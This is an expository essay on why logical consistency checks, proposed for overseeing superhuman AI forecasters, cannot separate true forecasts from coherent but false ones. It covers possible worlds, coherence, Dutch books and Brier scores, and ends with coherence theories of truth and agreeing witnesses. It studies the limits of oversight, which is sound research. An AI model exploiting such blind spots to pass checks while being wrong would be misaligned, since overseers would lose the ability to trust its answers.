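# Why adding more logical constraints cannot fix contingent truth

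## Possible worlds, contingent claims and consistency constraints

A consistency check tests whether several answers from one source could all be right at once. For example, a forecaster might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage of the same tournament. At least one of those numbers is wrong, because a team can't win the cup without getting past the group stage. Anyone can see this before any matches are played.

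AI safety researchers took an interest in such checks as a way to oversee AI systems whose answers humans cannot grade directly. Suppose an AI system forecasts better than any human, and people ask it how many climbers will have reached the top of Everest by 2040, or what the men's 100 metres record will be then. An overseer cannot grade the answers by human judgment, which is worse than the system's, or by the outcomes, which are more than a decade away. But the overseer can ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this as a general method, and the World Cup case is a variant of one of its checks. Each check pairs a relation among the questions, which humans can verify, with a relation that must then hold among the true answers, whatever those are. If the model's answers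 violate the second relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which.

Forecasters of this kind are close. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was about 20 points.

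All of these comparisons rest on questions with known outcomes. The forecasting platform Metaculus scored bots in spring 2026 on 297 questions, all of which resolved between January and May of that year. Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2040 this way. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that long-range questions are often the ones that matter most for decisions. Some proposals for safer AI also depend directly on trustworthy probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, cites Scientist AI, the research organisation LawZero's design for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Its training includes a penalty for probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

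### Worlds and claims

In philosophy, a *possible world* is a way things could be, complete enough to make every claim under discussion true or false. The *actual world* is the possible world that is the case. A battle that was won might have been lost, and a species that survived might have died out. Each of these alternatives happens in some other possible world.

A claim is *necessary* if it is true in every possible world, and *contingent* if it is true in some and false in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives an example in which John's only pets are two dogs. "All John's dogs are mammals" is necessary, while "All John's pets are mammals" is true but contingent, because John could have kept a canary.

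Contingency differs from uncertainty. Few people could name the trillionth decimal digit of pi, but that digit is the same in every possible world, so a claim about its value is either necessary or impossible. Who wins the next election is contingent, and it stays contingent even after everybody knows the result.

An *assignment* is a choice of true or false for each claim in a list, whether or not any possible world matches it. For example, claim A could be "people land on Mars by the end of 2035" and claim B "people land on Mars by the end of 2040". These two claims have four assignments. Both can be true, both can be false, or B can be true and A false, if the first landing comes in 2038. The fourth assignment, A true and B false, matches no possible world, because a landing by 2035 is also a landing by 2040. An assignment is *consistent* if it matches at least one possible world, so three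 of these four are consistent. The number of assignments doubles with each added claim, so twenty claims have over a million.

### Logical and substantive constraints

A *logical constraint* is a condition on a set of answers that the truth meets in every possible world. Examples are "a claim and its negation are not both true" and, for the Mars claims, "if A is true, B is true". "Logical" is used broadly here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* mentions the truth that nothing is both red and green all over. This does not follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but it holds in every possible world, so a condition based on it counts as a logical constraint.

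A *substantive constraint* holds in some possible worlds and fails in others. Common-sense regularities, such as that the post does not come on Sundays or that adults do not grow taller, are substantive constraints, and so are laws of nature. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set out the standard distinction, on which the logically necessary follows from the laws of logic and the physically necessary from the laws of nature. *Varieties of Modality*, in the same encyclopedia, discusses philosophers' disagreement about whether the laws of nature carry a necessity of their own. This disagreement matters little to the overseer of a forecaster, because people found physical laws by experiment, whatever the laws' status, and an overseer who uses one as a check is relying on that evidence.

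In practice, it is easy to mistake a substantive constraint for a logical one. Two of the checks that Fluri and his co-authors use look similar. One says that the number of people who will have climbed Everest cannot fall from one year to the next, and the other says that the men's 100 metres record cannot get slower. The Everest condition is logical, since anyone who has climbed the mountain by one year will still have climbed it by the next. The condition on the record is also logical if "record" means the fastest time anyone has run. If it means the officially recognised time, the condition is substantive and false, because athletics authorities have annulled 100 metres records after doping cases and gone back to a slower time.

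An *admissible world* is a possible world that the constraints and observations accepted so far do not rule out. For example, someone who looks out of the window and sees rain can rule out every world in which today is dry.

### From true and false to probabilities

Forecasters mostly answer in probabilities, so the constraints also need a probabilistic form. One way to get it is to give each possible world a weight, with more weight on likelier worlds and a total of 1. The probability of a claim is then the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

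For example, let A be "it rains on Saturday" and B be "it rains on Sunday". The worlds fall into four groups, and a forecaster might assign probability 0.4 to rain on both days, 0.2 to rain on Saturday only, 0.1 to rain on Sunday only and 0.3 to rain on neither. Then P(A) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and P(B) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The worlds where A is false have the remaining weight, so P(not A) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the worlds with rain on both days twice, so we subtract their weight once: P(A or B) = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7. This matches the total weight of the three rainy groups. Every world with a Mars landing by 2035 also has one by 2040, so the 2035 claim can never have more weight than the 2040 claim.

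| Relation between the claims | In every possible world | Condition on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of A and not-A is true | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) |
| Implication | A is never true while B is false | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Paraphrase | A and B are both true or both false | P(A) = P(B) |
| "And" and "or" | The number of true claims among A, B equals the number among "A or B", "A and B" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) |
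| Condition ("B, given A") | "A and B" is true exactly where A is true and B is too | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |

The last row uses a conditional probability, the share of A's weight that lies in worlds where B is also true. For the weekend it is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. Paleka and his co-authors use ten conditions, including all five in the table. Some of the others follow from these by simple algebra. P(A or B) is at most 1 and at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), so by the rule for "or", P(A and B) must lie between P(A) + P(B) − 1 and the smaller of the two probabilities. If the probability of rain is 0.6 for Saturday and 0.5 for Sunday, the probability of rain on both days can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

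Logic alone establishes only that range. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 to get exactly 0.3 assumes that rain on one day has no bearing on rain the next. That assumption is a substantive constraint, and it is a bad one for most climates.

Probabilities are *coherent* if a single probability distribution over possible worlds would produce them all. (The research literature often calls this "consistent".) The *coherent set* contains every coherent list of probabilities for the given questions. For the Mars claims, we can plot P(A), the probability of a landing by 2035, on one axis and P(B), the probability of a landing by 2040, on the other. The three kinds of world are then (0, 0) for no landing by 2040, (0, 1) for a landing between the two dates and (1, 1) for a landing by 2035. The coherent set is the triangle with these corners. A forecast of 20% for 2035 and 50% for 2040 lies inside it, since weights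 of 0.2 on an early landing, 0.3 on a later one and 0.5 on none produce those probabilities. A forecast of 50% for 2035 and 20% for 2040 lies outside because no weights can produce it. With more questions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid with as many dimensions as there are questions, and its corners are still the possible worlds.

### Dutch books

An older way to explain what is wrong with incoherent probabilities uses bets. Someone who gives a claim a 60% probability should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, priced at someone's stated probabilities, that makes them lose money whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A bettor can sell this forecaster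 a ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one ticket will pay, so the forecaster loses 20 cents if either party wins and $1.20 if an independent wins.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets like these to define "coherent" as a technical term. Degrees of belief are coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. This agrees with the definition based on possible worlds, because some set of bets guarantees a loss exactly when a finite list of stated probabilities fits no distribution over those worlds. The money is only a way to show the fault. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, someone with incoherent beliefs may decline to bet and lose nothing.

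"Whatever happens" must mean "in every possible world". A forecaster who gives 40% to a claim that everyone else knows to be true will lose money to all of them, but only because of a fact about the actual world. In some other possible world the same bets would have paid, so the forecaster is ill-informed but coherent. It is also coherent to give each of the two American parties a 40% chance of winning. That leaves 20% for somebody else, which only the electoral record shows to be strange.

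### Scores that need outcomes

Two other measures of a forecaster compare the probabilities with what happened. One is *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, claims given 70% come true 70% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the highest probabilities were much too high. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or higher, it rained half the time.

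The *Brier score*, from the same paper, is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Brier's worked example covers ten occasions, on three of which it rained. Suppose someone had said 30% every time. On the three wet occasions the gap is 0.7, which squares to 0.49, and on the seven dry ones it is 0.3, which squares to 0.09. The score is

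(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

This person is perfectly calibrated, because things they gave a 30% chance happened 30% of the time, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The actual forecasts in Brier's example varied from one occasion to the next and scored 0.095. (Brier added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the figures in the 1950 paper are twice as large.) Forecasting 50% every time always scores 0.25.

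Neither measure can be calculated for questions about 2040 until 2040, but coherence can be measured today using only the answers and the logical relations among the questions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) say this approach is attractive because it needs no outcome labels, so it applies where outcomes are unobserved or still to come. The alternative is an *anchor*, a piece of information about the actual world from outside the answers being checked, such as a resolved question or a label from a trusted source. Anchors are hard to get, and for the far future they are mostly unavailable, whereas an overseer can generate thousands of logical constraints with almost no effort.

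A forecaster can easily pass one consistency check by luck or by a trick, but Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster without a consistent model of the world would struggle to pass a wide variety of them. Whether enough of these constraints could replace knowledge of outcomes depends on how many possible worlds are still admissible after an overseer has applied every logical constraint.

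## Why every possible world passes every logical constraint

Every possible world is still admissible after an overseer has applied every logical constraint, so the constraints cannot favour the actual world over any other. The proof takes a few lines and rests almost entirely on the definition of a logical constraint.

### The proof

For any list of claims and any possible world w, each claim is either true or false in w, so exactly one assignment of truth values matches w. A logical constraint is, by definition, a condition that the matching assignment meets in every possible world, so the assignment for w meets it. The same is true of every constraint in any collection, even an infinite one. Since w can be any possible world, the assignment of every possible world passes every collection of logical constraints.

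Suppose one of the claims is contingent. Then it is true in some world u and false in some world v, and the assignments of u and v both pass every constraint. Someone who has only the constraints cannot tell whether the claim is true.

An overseer with unlimited time could reject every assignment that matches no possible world, because "the answers match some possible world" is itself a logical constraint. So logical constraints can at most narrow the assignments to exactly the consistent ones.

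This proof depends in a way on how "logical" is defined, so the remaining question is whether a given check is logical. If a check seems to have picked out the actual world, it must contain a condition that fails in some other possible world, and it is useful to find that condition.

### Three claims about the 2030 World Cup

Let A be "Argentina reaches the final of the 2030 World Cup", B "Argentina wins" and C "Brazil wins". There are eight ways to assign true or false to these claims, and two logical constraints apply to them: B implies A, and B and C cannot both be true.

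| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | Argentina misses the final and Brazil does not win |
| false | false | true | Brazil wins and Argentina misses the final |
| true | false | false | Argentina loses the final to a team other than Brazil |
| true | false | true | Argentina loses the final to Brazil |
| true | true | false | Argentina wins |
| false | true | false | Impossible: B without A |
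| false | true | true | Impossible: B without A, and two winners |
| true | true | true | Impossible: two winners |

Five assignments remain. Each row covers many possible worlds that differ in other ways, such as the scores and the weather, but for these claims we can count each row as one world.

Further logical checks remove none of the five worlds. The overseer could ask whether one of the two teams wins, whether Brazil fails to win, or whether Argentina loses in the final, but each row already gives consistent answers to all these questions. If the overseer learns that Argentina lost its semi-final, however, then A is false and only the first two rows are left. That one match result removes three worlds that no logical check could remove, although it leaves open whether Brazil wins.

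The rules of the tournament are contingent too. The 1950 World Cup had no final, and Uruguay became champions by finishing top of a group of four. In a possible world where the 2030 tournament uses that format, Argentina could become champions without reaching a final. "B implies A" is therefore a logical constraint only if we read "wins" as "wins the final match". That reading assumes there is a final, so if the organisers dropped it, B would be false even if Argentina became champions.

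### Two senses of "richer"

A set of constraints can become richer in two quite different ways. Both are relevant to the natural reply that two constraints are very few and that a richer set would do better.

One way to add constraints is for the overseer to recognise more logical relations. An overseer who treats the three claims as unrelated has eight assignments to consider. Noticing that B implies A leaves six, and noticing that B and C exclude each other leaves five. The overseer can now catch more mistakes, but the three rejected assignments never matched a possible world, so the number of admissible worlds is still five.

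The other way is to add substantive constraints. Suppose the draw puts Argentina and Brazil in the same half of the bracket. They can't meet in the final, so the overseer removes the fourth row and four worlds remain. This time the overseer has ruled out something that really could have happened, and knows to do that only because somebody looked at the draw.

A bolder substantive constraint would be that South American teams do not win World Cups in Europe. One might apply it to the 2030 tournament, most of which is due to take place in Spain, Portugal and Morocco. It would remove all three worlds in which Argentina or Brazil wins. But the constraint is based on past tournaments, and Brazil won in Sweden in 1958. An overseer who treated it as a rule of logic might reject a forecaster who was right about Brazil.

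### Certainty and mixtures

The same argument works for probabilities. A forecaster who is certain that w is the actual world gives 100% to every claim that is true in w and 0% to every other claim. These answers are coherent because they come from a probability distribution with all its weight on w. So one forecaster can be certain that Argentina will win, another can be certain that Brazil will win and Argentina will miss the final, and both will pass every check.

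A less confident forecaster might divide probability among the worlds, with 12% on Argentina winning, 3% on Argentina losing the final to Brazil, 5% on Argentina losing it to another team, 10% on Brazil winning with Argentina out of the final, and 70% on the remaining world. Adding the probabilities of the worlds in which each claim is true gives P(A) = 20%, P(B) = 12% and P(C) = 13%.

A mixture of possible worlds passes because each world in it passes. Most checks only involve adding, subtracting and comparing probabilities. If the 1s and 0s of every world meet such a condition, a weighted average of them does too. The check on conditional probabilities also involves multiplication, but every distribution meets it because it only restates the definition of a conditional probability.

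Conversely, every coherent forecast is a mixture of possible worlds, as in the triangle of Mars forecasts. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove both directions and credit the result to de Finetti.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, points out that a predictor whose answers are always coherent passes every coherence check, even when its answers have nothing to do with the outcomes. For example, someone could forecast a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in a desert. Kato's method looks for miscalibration without using outcomes, so it would find none in these forecasts. Kato therefore reads a result of zero as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

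### Banning certainty

An overseer might forbid answers of 0% and 100% because nobody should be certain about a football tournament. A forecaster who strongly favours one world can comply by keeping 99% of the weight on that world and spreading the other 1% evenly over all five. If the favoured world is the one where Argentina wins, it gets 99.2% and the others get 0.2% each. The forecasts are then 99.6% for Argentina reaching the final, 99.2% for Argentina winning and 0.4% for Brazil winning.

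These forecasts are coherent, and the same method works for any favoured world. If the forecaster favours a Brazilian win with Argentina out of the final, the three numbers are 0.6%, 0.2% and 99.4%. The ban has made both forecasters slightly less confident, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A lower ceiling, say 90%, would force them to be even less confident, but they could still favour different worlds. It would also forbid 100%, the right answer to "Will Argentina either win or not win?" A ban on certainty is not a logical constraint, because giving every statement its truth value, 1 or 0, violates the ban in every possible world.

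### Conditional questions

A forecaster can also pass the check on conditional questions, even though they ask about worlds that the forecaster does not expect. Suppose a forecaster is certain that Brazil will win and that Argentina will miss the final. The overseer asks, "If Argentina reaches the final, will it win?" The check is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where A is Argentina reaching the final and B is Argentina winning it. P(A) and P(A and B) are both zero, so the check becomes 0 = 0 × P(B given A), and any answer passes.

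The forecaster's conditional probabilities must also be consistent. For example, given that Argentina reaches the final, its chances of winning and of not winning must add up to 100%. The forecaster can meet all such constraints by ranking the five worlds, starting with the favoured one. To answer a conditional question, the forecaster finds the highest-ranked world in which the condition is true and answers according to that world. If Argentina wins in that world, the answer to the overseer's question is 100%.

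To see that this always works, take the general form of the check, with a condition H on everything:

P(E and F given H) = P(E given H) × P(F given E and H).

If E is true in the first world in the ranking where H is true, that world is also the first where E and H are both true, so each side equals 1 if F is true there and 0 if F is false. If E is false there, both sides are 0. *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting* describes a more general construction that uses a series of ordinary probability distributions instead of the ranked worlds.

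A forecaster who keeps 99% on a favourite doesn't need a ranking, since no world has zero weight. If Brazil is the favourite, Argentina reaches the final in three worlds of 0.2% each and wins in one of them, so the probability that Argentina wins given that it reaches the final is one third.

### Asking more questions

Adding questions does expose some bad forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes their checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, the last of which compares P(A) with the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not B. Answering 50% to each of the three World Cup claims is also coherent, because those answers follow from a 50% chance that Argentina wins and a 50% chance that Brazil wins with Argentina out of the final. But if the overseer adds a fourth question,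 whether France will win, answering 50% to all of them is no longer coherent, because three teams cannot each have a 50% chance of winning the same tournament.

Passing many different checks may well require a consistent model of the world, as Paleka and his co-authors expect, but a consistent model can still be inaccurate. A forecaster with a badly wrong distribution over possible worlds can use it to answer the question about France, and whatever the overseer asks next, without contradiction.

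De Finetti proved that a coherent forecaster can always find such an answer. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) states the result for someone who has coherent probabilities for a finite number of events and considers one more. Either the existing probabilities fix the new one, or any value in a certain closed interval is coherent. For example, the forecaster with 20% for A, 12% for B and 13% for C might be asked how likely Brazil is to beat Argentina in the final. That requires Argentina to reach the final and lose, which has probability 20% − 12% = 8%, so the answer cannot be higher than 8%, and any value from 0% to 8% is coherent. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) states the corresponding theorem for conditional questions.

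Counting assignments also shows that a new question never reduces the number of possibilities. The number of consistent assignments stays the same if the new answer already follows from the old ones in every world, and goes up otherwise. For example, asking whether the final will go to penalties splits each of the five worlds in two, making ten. A new question can still expose a forecaster who was incoherent.

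### Two coherent forecasts cannot be ranked by logic

An overseer may want to know which of two coherent forecasters who disagree sharply is more accurate. The table compares two forecasts from above by their Brier scores in each world, averaged over the three claims. A lower score is better. The cautious forecast is 20%, 12% and 13%, and the confident one is 99.6%, 99.2% and 0.4%.

| World | Cautious forecast | Confident forecast |
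|---|---|---|
| Argentina misses the final, Brazil does not win | 0.024 | 0.659 |
| Argentina misses the final, Brazil wins | 0.270 | 0.989 |
| Argentina loses the final to a team other than Brazil | 0.224 | 0.328 |
| Argentina loses the final to Brazil | 0.470 | 0.659 |
| Argentina wins | 0.477 | 0.00003 |

The cautious forecast is better in four of the five worlds, and the confident forecast is far better in the fifth, where Argentina wins. Being better in more worlds would be a reason to prefer the cautious forecast if the worlds were equally likely, but the two forecasters disagree about how likely each world is.

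Any two different coherent forecasts have this property, and for the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim probability p and the other gives it q. Take the second forecaster's squared error minus the first's, and average this difference over the worlds using the first forecaster's own weights. The claim is true with weight p and false with weight 1 − p, so the average is

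p × [(1 − q)² − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × [q² − p²] = (q − p)².

With several claims, we average these squares. The average is positive because the forecasts differ on at least one claim. An average can be positive only if at least one of its terms is, so the first forecaster scores better in some world. The same argument with the forecasters swapped shows that the second scores better in another world.

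Predd and colleagues prove the same for every *proper* scoring rule, one under which forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Choosing a different proper rule would therefore not help the overseer. Any test that ranked one coherent forecast above another would give the wrong verdict in some possible world. It does make sense to repair an incoherent forecast, because some coherent forecast scores better in every world.

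### What constraints add to observations

Logical constraints become much more useful when combined with observations. Suppose four football matches take place tomorrow. We make one claim for each match, that its number of goals will be odd, and one for each of the six pairs of matches, that their combined number of goals will be odd. These ten claims can be assigned true or false in 1,024 ways.

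The total for two matches is odd exactly when one match has an odd number of goals and the other an even number. So each claim about a pair comes with a parity constraint, which requires that an even number of the three claims about the pair and its two matches be true. The six constraints are independent, because each involves a pair claim that appears in none of the others. Each one therefore halves the number of assignments, and together they reduce it from 1,024 to 16.

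These 16 worlds are the ways in which four matches can each be odd or even. The constraints alone give no information about whether any one of the ten claims is true, since each claim is true in eight worlds and false in the other eight. But someone who looks up the results of the four matches can use the constraints to work out all ten answers, instead of checking each claim separately. Fewer than four yes/no observations are not guaranteed to be enough, because an unlucky answer rules out at most half of the remaining worlds.

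The choice of observations also matters. If someone learns the answers for all six pairs but for none of the single matches, two worlds remain, because swapping odd and even in all four matches doesn't change the answer for any pair. The six answers therefore leave every single match undecided, but learning the result of any one match would then settle all four.

### Relational response fields

Numerical answers can have the same blind spot. Suppose someone asks a language model for the value of an arithmetic expression, then asks again in different words, then asks for three times the value, and finally for the value plus 19. If the expression equals 48, the right answers are 48, 48, 144 and 67. A model that wrongly takes the value to be 50 could answer 50, 50, 150 and 69, and these answers fit together just as well. (Arithmetic is not contingent, so the full rules of arithmetic would expose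 the error, but these four questions don't.)

*Relational Response Fields* (Song, 2026) gives a general theory of such cases, covering sets of answers with linear relations between them, such as "equal to", "three times" or "19 more than". For each relation, there is a gap between an answer and the value that the relation predicts from another answer. Together these gaps make up the *relation defect*, which is zero when the answers are perfectly consistent.

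Song's "consistency blindness" theorem concerns changes to the answers that leave every gap unchanged, such as the change from 48 to 50 above. A procedure that receives only the gaps gets the same input before and after such a change, so it must give the same output, which cannot be right both times. Song also shows that in at least one of the two cases, the expected error is at least half the size of the change. For example, someone who knew that the value was either 48 or 50 could guess 49 and would be off by one either way.

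Song checked this on artificial data in which each answer was a list of four numbers and the true answers were known. When Song shifted all the answers together in a way that preserved the relations, the relation defect was 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, but the error relative to the truth was 0.877. Because Song constructed the shift to be undetectable, the test confirms the algebra but does not show how often language models make such errors.

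A second test added anchors, which are trusted values for individual answers. Twelve answers formed six separate pairs, with a relation inside each pair, and the task was to find and correct a single wrong answer. Without an anchor, a disagreement within a pair shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which. An anchor for either answer shows which. Since the error could be in any pair, correction was guaranteed only when all six pairs had an anchor. Song measures this with a number that is zero when some error of the permitted kind cannot be identified. The number stayed at zero until the sixth pair got its anchor, then rose to 0.524, and exact recovery began at the same point. In another test, Song repeated every relation up to 16 times, and the corresponding number stayed at 0.309.

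Relations between answers can sometimes identify the right one without any anchor. If three wordings of a question produce 48, 48 and 50, and at most one answer is wrong, then 48 is right. Song shows that a connected group of more than 2k answers can correct up to k errors. But "at most one answer is wrong" is a substantive constraint, and it is false if a model makes the same mistake in two of the three wordings. We can't tell from the answers alone whether that has happened.

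Song's results with real models fit this, though the differences are small. On 128 arithmetic problems, combining four related answers by majority vote lowered the accuracy of the two weakest models, from 19.5% to 18.0% and from 37.5% to 34.4%. It raised the accuracy of the two strongest, from 78.1% to 80.5% and from 87.5% to 89.1%. These are changes of two to four problems. When an exact arithmetic checker chose among the answers instead, the scores were 22.7%, 37.5%, 85.2% and 92.2%, all higher than with majority voting.

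The linear theory does not directly cover "implies" or "and", which the World Cup example needs. The proof from possible worlds covers them because it assumes only that each constraint holds in every world.

### Wittgenstein and Ramsey

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the idea behind this proof its best-known form in 1921, in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (available online from the Wittgenstein Project). The book treats a tautology as a statement that is true whichever of its basic parts are true or false. Wittgenstein's example is that someone who knows only that it is either raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather. A tautology "leaves to reality the whole infinite logical space", and adding more tautologies does not help because none of them has any content. Wittgenstein's tautologies are a narrower class than logical constraints in the broad sense used here, but the reasoning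 needs only that a statement is true in every world.

Wittgenstein also held that joining a tautology to another statement leaves that statement's content unchanged. This holds even in the example of the four matches, where six constraints made four observations as good as ten, because the four results already imply whether each pair's total is odd. Someone who saw every logical consequence at once would learn nothing from the constraints. People and AI systems miss many consequences, so the constraints help them learn more from what they have observed.

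Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who had worked on the English translation of the *Tractatus* as a student, extended the point to probability in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926. He distinguished a logic of consistency from a logic of truth, and placed the laws of probability in the first. These laws rule out certain combinations of degrees of belief, as ordinary logic rules out certain combinations of full beliefs. But people also want their beliefs to agree with the facts, and Ramsey remarked that it may be better to be right sometimes than to be consistent and never right.

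Ramsey's logic of truth studies which habits of forming beliefs tend to produce true ones. One example is the habit of expecting yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. He argued that the best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The laws of probability permit any figure from 0% to 100%, so finding the right one requires examining toadstools.

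## Coherent fictions and agreeing witnesses

Philosophers debating the *coherence theory of truth* were arguing about consistent but false accounts of the world before Wittgenstein or Ramsey wrote on the subject. The theory holds that a claim is true if it fits into a suitable system of other claims, whether or not it matches anything outside the system. To be coherent in this sense, the claims must be consistent and also support or explain each other. This differs from the coherence of probabilities.

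### A hanged bishop

In "On the Nature of Truth", Bertrand Russell (1907) pointed out that a coherent system of false claims could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". William Stubbs, a respected historian and Bishop of Oxford who died in 1901, was not hanged, but the claim would be true if fitting into a coherent system were enough to make a claim true.

Russell was attacking a book by the Oxford idealist Harold Joachim. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, argue that neither Joachim nor F. H. Bradley, the leading British idealist, held the theory that Russell refuted. In their reading, both men thought that a judgment is true only by being identical with reality, and that reality happens to be coherent. The objection is worth studying even if Russell aimed it at the wrong people.

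If an author added the hanging to an otherwise true history, it would contradict the account of the bishop's peaceful death. But the author could change that account too, along with the court records, the newspapers and the family's memories. The finished story would describe a possible world, so it would satisfy every logical constraint.

Russell strengthened the example in chapter 12 of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912, available online from Standard Ebooks). A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past that fits everything we now know but differs from the real past. For example, the novelist could change what Stubbs ate for breakfast on a day that nobody wrote about. Logic combined with everything now known therefore still leaves more than one admissible world. Russell did allow that coherence is often an important test of truth once some truths are known.

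Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, made a similar objection in a 1934 essay on the foundation of knowledge. He argued that if coherence were the criterion of truth, a fairy tale without contradictions would be as true as a chemistry textbook. Its author could set the tale on a distant star, where nobody could observe anything that conflicted with it. Schlick added that even this was unnecessary, because the author could just as well ask everybody else to change their statements to fit the tale.

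### Choosing among coherent systems

Bradley answered in a 1909 paper that a system of beliefs must be comprehensive as well as consistent. It must include everything that perception supplies, and it may not adopt one imagined world while ignoring the opposite one, which is just as easy to imagine. On this view, the Stubbs story fails because it leaves out what people saw of the real bishop.

Requiring a system to be comprehensive would not alone exclude the story of the hanged bishop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) points out that two systems can be equally large, and a complete history that includes the hanging answers as many questions as the true one. Bradley's reply succeeds only because it includes actual perceptions, which anchor the system to what happened, because if the bishop had been hanged, people would have perceived a hanging.

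Some idealists, as Russell describes in *The Analysis of Mind*, went further and held that any set of claims other than the whole truth is logically inconsistent. If so, the Stubbs story contains a contradiction that a sufficiently thorough reader would find, and only one world is possible. Joachim, in *Coherence Theory of Truth*, accordingly rejected the distinction between necessary and contingent truths. This would fully answer the proof from possible worlds, which applies only if some claims are contingent, but it requires a contradiction in the Stubbs story, and nobody has produced one.

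Otto Neurath, Schlick's opponent within the Vienna Circle, thought people can compare statements only with other statements, never with reality. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They might have to reject even a report of an observation, which he called a protocol sentence, if it conflicted with the rest of science. Schlick objected that this cut science off from the world. He held that momentary observations, such as seeing two lines meet, give science fixed points of contact with the world.

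Carl Hempel defended Neurath in 1935 and conceded that logic does not distinguish the true system from its rivals. He identified the true system by the historical fact that people, especially the scientists of our culture, have adopted it. This answers the Bishop Stubbs objection, because nobody believes the system in which he was a murderer.

Hempel's reply depends on which statements scientists accept, a contingent fact that can be learned only by observing them. Ralph Walker showed in 1989 that the contents of a system cannot supply this fact, because a fictional history can include the claim that everybody believes it. Defenders of the theory answer that they can admit that people actually hold one set of beliefs without giving up their account of truth. That may rescue the theory, but anyone choosing between two histories still has to look outside both. Scientists' acceptance is also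 only as reliable as their methods. If they had copied their statements about a distant star from a fairy tale, their acceptance would not be evidence about the star.

Laurence BonJour developed the most careful reply in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). The book is about what makes beliefs justified and does not define truth as coherence. BonJour requires a system to contain *cognitively spontaneous* beliefs, which occur to a person without inference or choice, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. The system must also include the claim that many kinds of spontaneous belief are reliable. New observations can then upset the system at any time. BonJour argues that if the system still stays coherent over a long period, the best explanation is that it is roughly accurate.

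A novelist could formally satisfy this requirement by giving the characters diaries full of spontaneous observations and making them trust what they wrote, so as a condition on the contents of a system, it does not exclude fiction. BonJour's argument depends on facts about the actual world: that the observations really occurred to someone, and that the world is what usually causes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most if not all influential coherence theorists give beliefs close to experience a special role of this kind, and BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

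### Five witnesses

Coherentists have a more persuasive example in the courtroom, where agreement between witnesses does seem to lead to the truth. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone might confirm the story only slightly, but together they make it highly probable, because witnesses who were not telling the truth would be unlikely to agree. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing a marble from a very large number and getting the single white one every time.

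Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, including John, and five witnesses all name John. Each witness has a 1 in 21 chance of having recognised the culprit, and otherwise picks one of the ten names at random. If John is guilty, the probability that a given witness names him is 1/21 + 20/21 × 1/10 = 3/21. If he is innocent, it is 20/21 × 1/10 = 2/21. Each witness is therefore 1.5 times as likely to name John if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

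The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. John's initial 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five reports give odds of 1/9 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.84, or a probability of 0.84/1.84 ≈ 46%.

Suppose that four of the witnesses repeated what the fifth had told them. They would have done so whether the fifth was right or wrong, so only one factor of 1.5 remains and the probability that John is guilty is about 14%. If all five picked names at random, their reports are equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent, and the probability stays at 10%.

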